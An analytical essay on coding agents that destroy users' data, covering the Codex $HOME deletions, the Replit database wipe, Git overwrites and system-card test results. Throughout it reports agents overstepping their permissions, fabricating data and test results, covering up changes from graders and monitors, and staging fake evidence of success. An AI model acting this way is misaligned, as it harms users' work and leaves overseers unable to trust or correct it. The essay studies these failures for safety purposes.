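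Shumer's case is the best explained. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) dates it to 10 July and says that a review subagent filled in the variable `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. This command deletes Shumer's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and most other personal files. He stopped it, but too late to save much.

`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system makes available to every program a user runs. It contains the location of the user's home directory, where many programs store their settings. A developer who wants to test a program without disturbing the real settings can point `$HOME` at an empty temporary folder during the test and delete the folder afterwards.

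Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, gave OpenAI's account of the deletions in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". Most commonly, he wrote, the user had switched on full access and was running Codex without its sandbox or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions. Codex's model would try to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory but, he wrote, it "makes an honest mistake and mistakenly deletes $HOME instead".

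He didn't say exactly how the mistake happens, but it is easy to construct an example. Suppose an agent runs three commands:

1. `export HOME=/tmp/trial`, which points the variable at a temporary folder;
2. the program it wants to test;
3. `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes whatever folder the variable names.

If all three run in one shell session, the third deletes the temporary folder. But if the harness starts a new session for each command, the setting from the first command is gone by the third, and `$HOME` again means the user's real home directory. The text of the third command is the same in both cases, but printing the variable's value before deleting anything would show which directory it refers to.

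In Sottiaux's account, the agent faces no obstacle. It creates a temporary folder as preparation and deletes it to tidy up, so a deletion of this kind is an accident, however bad the result. Shumer's case was one, and by this standard so was Kudish's, because the agent had already finished its task and had no obstacle left to work around.

Lemos's case is harder to classify. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't fit it, because `$HOME` wasn't involved. Integration tests, which check whether the parts of a system work together, often begin by emptying a database so that every run starts from the same state. They can destroy a production database if they connect to it by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* links the complaints to a warning in OpenAI's system card that the model may look for alternatives and take destructive actions when it should ask the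 user, and that instructions to be especially persistent make this worse. That behavior would count as over-recovery, but nobody has reported that anything was blocking the model when it emptied Lemos's database, so the case doesn't yet meet the definition.

### What OpenAI changed

Vaughan's main complaint was about permissions. He wrote that every deletion reported by 20 July had happened in full-access mode with no sandbox. Under the sandbox's default limits, a command to delete the home directory would have failed, and tests could not have reached a database on someone else's server. The same defaults make `.git` read-only, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. A similar rule on Craig's computer would probably have saved his project's history, though not necessarily his working files.

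The causes are less clear in later reports. In *On August 12, 2026, between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion* (2026), a user of the Codex app for Windows reported on OpenAI's forum that a deletion had reached the root of the C: drive and the Program Files folder. The cause is unknown. In another thread there, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had granted full access asked the agent to clean "generated/runtime junk" out of a repository and lost a small folder outside it. That fits Vaughan's pattern. But another user in the same thread reported in September that documents had disappeared from a Mac with the sandbox on, although the log contained no delete command. Codex may not have caused that loss, but if it did, full access can't be the whole explanation.

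OpenAI responded in July by beginning to change the developer message (the standing instructions that accompany a user's request) and to steer people towards safer permission settings, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. The company also planned further safeguards and promised a post-mortem. Vaughan notes that version 0.144.5 of Codex classified a wider range of deletion commands as dangerous.

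The August changes dealt more directly with the mistake. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stricter automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) to discourage destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, relaying The Decoder, adds that delete commands now verify their target before they run. OpenAI also removed one way that Codex could enter full-access mode unintentionally. Some users may therefore never have chosen the mode that Vaughan blames, which weakens the case against them.

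A ban on reusing `$HOME` prevents one mistake with one variable, while a check on the target catches any mistake that sends a deletion to the wrong place. An incident with Claude that August shows why the difference matters. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clear up temporary files left by his agents. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, and it did. The test's cleanup then used a variable with the same name as the one that held the dangerous path, and deleted the home directory.

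This was another plain accident, since the test had passed and the agent had no obstacle to work around. OpenAI's instruction about system variables wouldn't have prevented it, because the variable belonged to the test, not the operating system. Checking the target of the final command would have prevented it. Tom's Hardware suspects that an automatic switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, contributed, since the stronger Claude Fable 5 might have detected the name clash. That is possible, but nobody has repeated the test with both models.

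### Why a false belief is enough

Most of these commands would have been reasonable if the agent's beliefs had been true. Moving files into a new folder is safe when the folder exists, and deleting `$HOME` is safe when it names a temporary folder. An ordinary goal and an unchecked false belief are enough to explain the damage, without supposing that the agent wanted to destroy the files or didn't care about losing them.

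Programs with no goals, and so no drive to finish a job, fail in the same way, and programmers have been losing files like this for decades. A commenter on Slashdot's Gemini story gives the example of a shell script that moves to a target folder and then deletes everything in the current one. If the target doesn't exist, the first command fails but the script continues, and the second command deletes the contents of the folder it was already in.

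Losing the files also defeated the purpose of both tasks. Gupta wanted his files in a new folder, and Craig wanted a test copy of a project that had to remain intact. An agent trying to complete either task had good reason to keep the files. The PocketOS agent also seems to have had a false belief, about what the volume served, but it knew that it lacked the access to delete anything, so ignorance can't explain why it searched for a token.

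The chance *p* that an agent issues a destructive command nobody asked for therefore has two parts:

p = p₁ + p₂, where p₂ = f × (1 − c)

p₁ covers commands that the agent would send even if it knew what they would destroy, and p₂ covers those it would send only by mistake. The chance that the agent reaches a dangerous step with a false picture of the machine is *f*, and *c* is the chance that it then checks and discovers the error. With invented figures, if *f* is 1 in 100 and *c* is 9 in 10, p₂ is 1 in 1,000. If *c* rises to 99 in 100, p₂ falls to 1 in 10,000 with no change in the agent's goals. Only p₁ measures a willingness to destroy data for the sake of a task, so a baseline that combines the two will overstate that willingness.

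A serious objection to treating p₂ as an innocent mistake is that checking takes an extra step, and an agent whose training rewarded finished tasks might have learned to skip it. A drive to complete tasks would then still be involved, one stage earlier, because it left the false belief unchecked. The incidents don't rule this out. But Craig's agent wrote a safeguard and Guillemot's was testing one, so haste doesn't explain those two cases very well. It remains a possible explanation for Gemini CLI.

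An experiment could separate the two explanations better than any incident report. Researchers could give an agent Gupta's request, make `mkdir` fail, and vary only whether a message then states plainly that the folder doesn't exist. If the agent moves the files only when it hasn't seen the message, it was acting on a mistaken belief that the folder existed. That belief can't explain the move if the agent reads the message and moves the files anyway.

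## Forced overwrites of other people's changes

Coding agents often work on files that people are editing at the same time. A person's change can break a test, conflict with the agent's next edit or block an upload. Git has several commands that can get the agent past these problems by erasing that person's work.

### What each command destroys

Git can sometimes recover an uncommitted edit, but only if the user staged it with `git add`, which saves a copy in Git's database.

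| Command | What it destroys | What Git can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | All uncommitted edits to tracked files | Earlier commits, and the contents of staged edits |
| `git checkout -- file` | Unstaged edits to that file | The staged or last committed version |
| `git clean -xfd` | Files and folders that Git doesn't track | Usually nothing |
| `git push --force` | Colleagues' commits on the shared branch | Those commits, if somebody still has a copy |

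After a hard reset, `git fsck --lost-found` can retrieve staged contents, though without their file names. The `x` in the clean command makes it also delete files on the project's ignore list, which often include local settings and passwords that the team keeps out of the history. When given a file name, the checkout command replaces that file without warning, although Git refuses to switch branches if that would overwrite an uncommitted edit.

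After a force push, the colleague who wrote the lost commits usually still has them and can push them again. A safer option, `--force-with-lease`, blocks the push if the shared branch has changed since the person pushing last fetched it. This protects commits that person hasn't fetched, but not ones they have fetched and left out of the new version.

### An edit that the agent didn't make

Suppose a shop's `shipping.py` sets a delivery charge of 5, and the owner asks an agent to add a surcharge for heavy parcels. The agent writes the surcharge and starts the tests. Meanwhile, the owner raises the delivery charge to 6 in the same file, because the courier has raised its prices, and saves it.

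A test now fails because it expected 5 and got 6. The agent never wrote a 6, so it concludes that something is wrong with the file. It runs `git checkout -- shipping.py`, which restores the committed version, and adds the surcharge again. The tests pass and the agent reports success. The file now has the surcharge but the old delivery charge, and Git can't recover the owner's edit because the owner never staged it.

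This is over-recovery on a small scale. The failing test had harmed nothing, and the agent could have asked about the 6. Running `git diff` first would have shown the changed line but not who changed it, because Git records an author only when somebody commits. To work that out, the agent would have to compare the file with its own earlier edits, and in a long session it may have only a summary of them.

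The agent could do the same damage without Git by rewriting the whole file from the older copy in its prompt. A rule against dangerous Git commands wouldn't prevent that.

### OpenAI's simulated user

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. The company didn't say how much more likely.

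OpenAI responded by changing the reinforcement learning. While the model worked on a training task, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes. It used the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it also added an instruction in Codex to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

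The first four avoidance scores below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). The later ones come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, *GPT-5.5 System Card* and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (all 2026). Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
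| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |

*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* welcomes the rise to 0.88 but points out that it leaves 12% of cases in which the model didn't avoid a destructive action. A user's risk in an ordinary session should be much lower, because OpenAI plants the conflicting changes on purpose. (Anthropic tests its models for destructive coding behaviour too.)

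It is hard to tell how much the training helped. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model known to have had it, scored only 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. Scores rose most with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added the instruction to ask. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra cautious prompts, so the prompts may well account for much of the improvement.

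For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to train the caution into the model instead of relying on those prompts. Sol scored 0.83, below the 0.88 that GPT-5.5 scored when OpenAI retested it for comparison. The smaller Terra and Luna models scored 0.81 and 0.73. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi approved of the change in method but found this a scary place for performance to get worse. Sol deleted users' files that July mostly because of a different mistake, the mix-up over `$HOME`, which a test of conflicting edits might not catch.

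A model can also score well on avoidance by getting little done. The GPT-5.6 card therefore adds a stricter measure, which counts a run only if the model finishes the task correctly and overwrites nothing it should have kept. GPT-5.5 and Sol both score 0.44 on this measure. This means that in about 39% of its runs, Sol left the user's changes alone but failed at the task.

The two right-hand columns come from a test in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session and leave the user's in place. This is harder because the instruction to undo gives the agent a reason to delete, and the agent must know which lines it wrote. GPT-5.3-Codex did well at avoiding overwrites but preserved the user's work in only 8% of these cases. GPT-5.5 did far better, though it still failed to preserve it in 43%.

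OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a newer model, reports how often Sol and Astra took destructive actions in simulated workplace applications such as email and project management. Without OpenAI's policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol took them in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. With the policy, neither did. These results are encouraging, but the tasks differ too much from work in a shared code repository for the figures to be added to the earlier series.

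### Outdated notes

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as which version of a program is installed or what rules apply to a branch, and these notes can go out of date. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that a branch is unprotected. The team has since protected the branch, which in this example means that nobody may force-push to it. The agent relies on the old note and proposes a push with `--force-with-lease`. That option doesn't prevent the mistake, because it checks for new commits, not for the team's rules.

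StateWise is a program that steps in before the agent acts. Suppose the agent's planner P, given a task T and the retrieved notes S, proposes the action

a = P(T, S)

StateWise takes one note r at a time, removes or changes it, and has the agent plan again with the altered notes, I_r(S). The note is decision-critical if

P(T, I_r(S)) ≠ a

In the example, changing the note about the branch changes the action, so StateWise has to verify that note. It looks up facts such as branch rules with read-only commands and asks the developer about intent. Then it saves the correction, has the agent plan again, and checks the new action before allowing it. The agent opens a pull request instead, so the team can review the changes before merging them.

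Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding cases, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main planner. They varied only one note in each case.

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct note | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong note | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Note removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong note, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

This is close to the experiment needed in the case of Gupta's lost folder, because it changes only the agent's information. Every unsafe action that appeared when the note was wrong and disappeared when it was correct belongs to the last section's p₂, the commands an agent sends only by mistake. But p₁ could still be above zero, because finding no unsafe actions in 150 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and perhaps few of those cases put a correctly informed agent under any pressure to break a rule.

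The agents were also poor at checking for themselves. In another comparison, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the current workspace and refresh its information, but let it decide when and what to inspect. It did so in 105 of 150 cases, and still took an unsafe action in 15.3% of all cases. Requiring approval for each action prevented unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of cases ended correctly. Refusing a force push leaves the wrong note in place, where it can mislead the agent again. In sequences of four related tasks, agents with a wrong note got 1.0% of the later tasks right, compared with 92.7% when StateWise could correct the note.

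These cases are constructed, each with one faulty note and simulated replies from developers. In 100 recorded sessions of real use, Peng and colleagues found 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it. A model picked out the candidates, so the number is rough.

A force push based on an outdated note is over-recovery if Git first rejects an ordinary push and the agent, believing that the rules allow it, forces the push through and destroys a colleague's commits. The same note could also lead an agent to force-push when nothing has blocked it, which wouldn't be over-recovery.

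### What the agent is protecting

If the shop owner changed the delivery charge to 6 again and the agent changed it back again, the agent would be restoring the file to the state its plan depends on. It might do the same after an edit by a code formatter or another agent. An onlooker might think the agent was resisting human control, but its continued operation doesn't depend on the delivery charge.

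A survival drive is easier to confuse with a general tendency to undo unexpected changes when the changed file concerns the agent itself. For example, the owner might edit a settings file to lower the number of steps the agent may take, and the agent might restore the old number. This is survival-like behaviour because it lets the agent run for longer, but an agent that reverts any unexpected change would do the same. Restoring the limit suggests a survival drive only if the agent reverts such edits more often than equally disruptive edits to unrelated settings, such as delivery charges.

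OpenAI's finding doesn't show whether its models knew whose work they were undoing. Some evidence suggests that they confuse other people's work with their own. When OpenAI replayed samples of its own staff's coding sessions, GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. The low scores for undoing only the agent's own changes also fit this explanation, but it probably isn't the only one. According to the GPT-5.6 card, Sol's written reasoning describes its plans to delete or revert existing material more explicitly than GPT-5.5's does. OpenAI warns that this makes the behaviour easier to see but doesn't mean that it happens more often. An agent that writes down such a plan knows that it is about to remove something that was already there, even if it doesn't know that a person needs it.

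The same card describes a case inside OpenAI, summarised by an automated monitor, in which Sol clearly had reason to stop. A user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, shut down the programs running on them and force-removed their worktrees. A worktree is an extra working copy of a repository, and Git won't remove one that contains uncommitted changes unless the user forces it. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost. It stopped when the user objected, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to resist human control, though it may have had little left to delete by then.

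## What agents do and say after the damage

An agent that deletes a table might benefit from hiding the deletion, because a user who finds out may stop the agent, take away its access or switch to another product. Since the agent gains nothing for itself from the deletion, concealment is what looks most like self-protection in these incidents. Evidence about the deletion doesn't settle whether the agent tried to hide it.

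### When the Replit agent's inventions appeared

The Replit agent made most of its fabrications before it deleted Lemkin's database, according to Lemkin's own posts as dated by TechTarget and by Gil in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. Many retellings instead describe a cover-up. According to SFist (2025), the agent deleted the database and then tried to hide this by fabricating reports and user data. The headline of Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) gives the same order.

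| July 2025 | What Lemkin reported |
|---|---|
| By the 13th or 14th | Fake reports, invented people, and a parallel fake algorithm that made the app seem to work |
| 17th | More fake data and fake reports, and false claims about a unit test |
| 18th | The database is gone, and the agent had claimed that unit tests passed |
| 19th | The rollback works, although the agent had called it impossible |

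On the 17th, Lemkin accused the agent of "covering up", but he meant bugs in the app. The Register lists the 4,000 fictional people among the agent's other errors without giving a date, so it is harder to tell when the agent made them up.

One false claim may be connected to the deletion itself. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes Lemkin's thread of 18 July, in which he wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it". The agent had told him that the unit tests passed, and he discovered the deletion only when a batch job failed and he pressed for an explanation. If the database was already empty when the agent reported those results, the report delayed the discovery. The report could still have been accurate, because unit tests check small pieces of code, often with stand-in data, and can pass while the real database is empty. Lemkin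 didn't publish the test output.

The message in which the agent reported the empty database as a discovery is a more plausible example of concealment. If the agent's own push had destroyed the records, the message left out the most important fact, but it may have been true if the tables were already empty before the push.

### The rollback that worked

The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version of his database. He tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. Fortune reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

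Concealment is a poor explanation for this claim, because an agent that wanted to hide the damage would have played it down, and this one exaggerated it. Self-protection is possible, but nothing else in the record points to it. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including database changes and the "AI conversation context", so the agent could have been trying to keep some of its own recent conversation. To have that motive, it would have had to know that a rollback erases the conversation, and lie about the effect on the database, which the documentation describes in the same sentence.

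Ignorance has better support. According to TechTarget, Masad explained that the agent had been working without the right internal documentation, a gap the company had begun to fix. In most software projects, going back to an earlier version of the code leaves the database as it is, so an agent answering from general knowledge would probably get Replit's feature wrong. Even the documentation might have misled it, since it described a rollback of the "development environment" and Lemkin called his database production. (Replit's *Data recovery* now lists a separate recovery method for each.)

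Ignorance doesn't explain why the agent sounded so certain, though, because it could have said it didn't know. Instead it presented a guess as fact and added that the versions had been destroyed, which can't have been right. A user who believed this would have started rebuilding the database by hand. If the agent had called the push safe without checking, it had already made much the same mistake.

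### Agents that report the damage

Other agents have promptly told users about the damage they caused. TechRadar reports that after Claude Code deleted Craig's 48,218 live files, it wrote "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something" and described what it had done. Futurism describes a similar message from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, which deleted a folder of photographs covering nearly two decades after the developer Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop. Its message began "I need to stop and be honest with you about something important" and explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on what the agent took to be a separate, empty folder.

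Both agents reported the damage to the person best placed to switch them off, which is weak evidence against a drive to protect themselves. Craig could hardly have overlooked 48,000 missing files, so hiding the loss would have failed. Published cases also can't show how often agents disclose what they have done, because people tend to share frank admissions, while a well-hidden deletion may never be discovered.

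The PocketOS confession is different because Crane asked for it. It opens with a rule against guessing, apparently quoted from the agent's instructions, written in capitals and containing a swear word. The agent then wrote that it had guessed, and listed the principles it had violated. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing".

Crane could confirm some of the confession from the session, including that he hadn't asked for a deletion and that the agent hadn't opened Railway's documentation before sending the command. He couldn't confirm that the agent had guessed, because no log records what produced the command. When asked what went wrong, the agent may simply have taken the wording from its instructions, which forbade guessing, and it might well have confessed to rushing if they had said "never rush" instead.

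### What a confession is evidence of

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model has the text of the session to work from, or a summary of it, and a stranger with the same text could often do as well. Willison (2025) quotes a good example. Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac, and Claude, given the log, found the command responsible:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The last item, `~/`, is the user's home directory, which explains how the files disappeared. Claude could work this out without any memory of the act. Claude also wrote that the agent had included `~/` "accidentally", but the command alone can't show why the model included it.

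The way users question an agent can make its account of the damage less reliable. Lemkin's question about the deletion already stated that the agent had done it. According to Tom's Hardware, he then had it rate the catastrophe, which it put at 95 out of 100, and when he probed for reasons, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". At his request, it also wrote an apology letter, which he found "full of half truths". He said that by the end of a weekend of such exchanges, it had "finally admitted it lied on purpose".

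A small calculation shows how much the question matters. Let H be the hypothesis that the agent's command deleted the data, and E the agent's admission that it did. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction is how often a guilty agent would admit the deletion, divided by how often an innocent one would. In an invented example, a guilty agent admits it 95% of the time, and an innocent one admits it 80% of the time because the question assumes guilt. The fraction is then about 1.2, so a user who was 50% sure the agent was guilty should be only 54% sure after an admission. The leading question does harm by making a false confession nearly as likely as a true one. If the user instead asks "What happened to the database?" and false admissions fall to 10%, the fraction is 9.5 and an admission should make the user 90% sure.

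An agent's excuses are no more reliable than its confessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, describes an earlier version of the model that had been told to take only read-only actions. It tried to post a comment on GitHub and attached a false note to the command calling it a dry run. When the system blocked the command, the model said it had been an accident. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his notes "by accident", which may be true, but its statement alone doesn't establish that.

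The same document gives a reason to doubt "panicked" in particular. Anthropic's researchers used stories about characters feeling different emotions to find the corresponding patterns in the model's internal activity. They then cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them. Strengthening the patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and destroy more, while strengthening those for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Even when the researchers didn't alter the patterns, the positive ones tended to be stronger before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think.

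The only measurements available suggest that something closer to calm comes before the damage. Lemkin's agent may have written "panicked" because a person would write that in an apology. However, the agent ran on older Claude models, paranoia isn't quite the same as panic, and a pattern that represents an emotion doesn't necessarily mean that the model feels it.

### How well models can explain themselves

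A model's explanations may sometimes be accurate. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model does, and *Introspective Coupling* (2026) notes that models' explanations of their outputs can be unfaithful. Suppose a coding agent says that it deleted a table because of an error message. A researcher could test this by running the same task 100 times with the message and 100 times without it. If the agent deletes the table equally often in both cases, the message wasn't the reason.

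A model's explanation can still be true by coincidence, so *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also requires that the model give the explanation because it is true, not because it separately learned to say something that fits. In its experiments, researchers trained models to decide according to certain preferences, then asked about those preferences in a separate conversation. The models learned to act on the preferences much earlier in training than they learned to describe them. At one late stage, a model scored 0.92 on the decisions and 0.83 on the faithfulness of its descriptions, although nobody had trained it to describe itself.

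So a model can acquire some self-knowledge without being taught any, but its habits may change before that self-knowledge does. If the same is true of coding agents, one that has recently learned to force its way past obstacles could still describe itself as careful.

Training can improve models' self-reports. *Introspective Coupling* found that when a model's behaviour drifted during training, its explanations followed the new behaviour, even though its training examples still described the old behaviour. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals inside their own networks, such as the activity of single neurons. With ordinary training, a model could produce a report without using the signal it was supposed to describe. Training that intervened on the signals made the reports depend on them more.

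These experiments use narrow questions whose answers the researchers can check. Explaining a deletion after a long session is much harder. An agent's explanation is most trustworthy when the log can confirm it, but the user needs it least in those cases because they can consult the log instead.

### Undisclosed destruction in Anthropic's tests

Outside observers don't need to know an agent's motives to measure whether it discloses damage. Anthropic measured this in April 2026 with its automated audit, in which one model constructs scenarios and plays the user while another judges the tested model's behavior. The audit ran about 2,300 investigations per model. The judge scored each investigation for deception and for reckless tool use, meaning consequential actions that went beyond the request and could be hard to reverse.

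Anthropic plotted each investigation's score for destructive actions against its score for incomplete disclosure. Some investigations of the earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and an earlier version of Mythos Preview, scored high on both, meaning the agent did something destructive and didn't fully disclose it. No investigations of the final Mythos Preview scored high on both.

This is the best systematic evidence on disclosure, but it doesn't prove that the final model always owns up. The rate of undisclosed destruction, *u*, is a product:

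u = r × h

where *r* is the chance that the agent does something destructive and *h* is the chance that it then hides it. The final model was also less reckless, so *u* could have fallen mostly because of *r*. Suppose it had committed only 20 serious destructive acts in the whole audit and disclosed them all. That would still be compatible with hiding up to about 14% of them.

The model may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Monitoring of real use inside the company avoids most of this problem and supports the same conclusion. It detected clear cover-ups by earlier versions in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version, though it may have missed some.

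### Hiding without self-interest

In one of the cover-ups that Anthropic examined closely, an earlier version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files. It inserted code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. According to a comment in the code, the deletion was meant to keep later comparisons between files clean. That explanation was plausible, but the main reason was probably to hide the change, because Anthropic's researchers found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation active in the model as it wrote and ran the clean-up.

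In the other case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer, and the internal evidence suggests that this was an accident. The model then submitted the number without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

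Neither agent destroyed data, and as far as the descriptions show, neither was hiding anything that could have gotten it shut down. The second was protecting an answer that the user might otherwise have rejected. Anthropic is fairly confident that in the serious incidents the agents were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a separate hidden goal.

Training by reward could produce such behaviour without giving a model any interest in itself. Suppose a grader reads only the agent's final report. It gives 1 point for a report of success and *g* points for an honest report of damage. It detects hidden damage with probability *d*, and then takes away *k* points. On average, hiding earns more than disclosing if

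(1 − d) − dk > g

When *d* is 0.1, *k* is 1 and *g* is 0.3, the average reward is 0.8 for hiding damage and 0.3 for honesty, so training makes hiding more common even though the formula has no term for the agent's survival. If the grader catches half of the hidden damage, the average reward for hiding falls to zero, below the reward for honesty.

If this is right, agents should also fake success when they have no damage to hide, and they do. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking for evidence of a bug and getting a convincing video from Codex of a feature working before a code change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the failure by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage it. The Replit agent's early fabrications look similar, since they made an unfinished app appear to work days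 before the agent deleted the database. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's training also found the model inventing missing input data, misreporting tool results, and putting placeholder data into what looked like production systems. In one case, the model reasoned internally about how to keep a grader from noticing certain actions, but its written reasoning didn't mention this.

An Anthropic experiment complicates this explanation. The researchers took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the act, and had two versions of the model continue them: the final model and the pretrained model, which had learned only to predict text and hadn't yet been trained to be an assistant. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were noticeably more common in the final model, while deception and concealment were somewhat less common. This suggests that the later training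 encouraged the model to cut corners but didn't, on balance, teach it to hide things.

The comparison is imperfect, because the transcripts may already have contained hints of deception that the pretrained model could pick up. But that model would continue them with a cover-up even though no one had yet rewarded it for completing a task. It had learned from human writing, in which people who break things often try to hide it, so some concealment by agents may be imitation.

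## How often agents destroy data, and under what conditions

Calculating a baseline rate for obstacle removal requires counting the sessions in which nothing went wrong as well as those that made the news. Several groups have tried, and their figures for destructive behaviour range from about 1 in 1,900 to nearly 1 in 2, mostly because they counted different things.

### Collected incidents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing a file system, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues. It excludes cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

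Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Writes could be as bad as deletions, since agents emptied files or replaced real data with invented data. In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where the project's Git history can't help reverse it. Where the outcome is known, the harm was permanent in 40% of cases and easy to undo in 31%.

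Among the cases in the same collection where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. Frank admissions like the one Craig received are therefore a minority even in public reports, where they should be over-represented. Zhong and colleagues say the agent lied in the remaining 11%, but one of their examples is an agent that claimed to have fixed bugs it hadn't fixed, and it may have believed the claim.

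A few of the reports look like over-recovery. One agent, trying to fix a missing header (a small file the program needed to compile), removed the whole set of compiling tools. Another corrupted a settings file while installing a server, then deleted the file along with all the server configurations and access tokens in it. However, the classification of causes has categories such as the model pursuing the wrong goal (76 of the 290 reports) and misusing a tool (27), but none for obstacles, so it doesn't show what share of the deletions followed an error.

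It is more informative about how instructions fail. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction it had received. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when it shortened a long session, so a more obedient model couldn't have prevented the failure. In 77, shell commands bypassed the rules that the harness applied to its own file tools, since an agent that isn't allowed to delete a file with the built-in tool can often still run `rm`.

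None of this gives a rate, because a list of incidents has no denominator. The number of reports about an agent is roughly

reports = n × p × q

where n is the number of sessions people run with it, p is the chance that a session does harm, and q is the chance that somebody publishes the harm where researchers will find it. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61. If people had run three million sessions with Claude Code and one million with Codex (both figures are invented), Claude Code would have the lower rate, at 32 reports per million sessions against 61.

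The percentages have the same weakness, because the reporting rate q depends on the kind of harm. If users are twice as likely to report a deletion as an overwrite, overwrites outnumber deletions by more than two to one. For a loss that nobody notices, q is zero. Zhong and colleagues point out that users may miss deleted code, especially when the errors go away. This makes over-recovery particularly hard to count, because a deletion that clears an error also removes the sign that would have made the user look.

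Zhong and colleagues also tested whether agents would repair damage if they could see it. They built a file system that shows the agent the changes each command made and lets it undo them, then gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many agents that carry on after doing damage would repair it if they knew about it.

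### Ordinary sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a known number of sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, so rates can be calculated from their data. The 20,574 recorded sessions came from 1,639 repositories, which developers had made public. The language model GPT-5.4 searched the logs for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed nearly half of the findings for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

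It is easy to misread what they found. "Self-initiated overreach" makes up 10.20% and "operational execution error" 2.87%, but these are shares of the episodes, not of the sessions. Converted, they are

0.1020 × 16,118 ≈ 1,644 episodes, or 8.0 per 100 sessions

0.0287 × 16,118 ≈ 463 episodes, or 2.2 per 100 sessions

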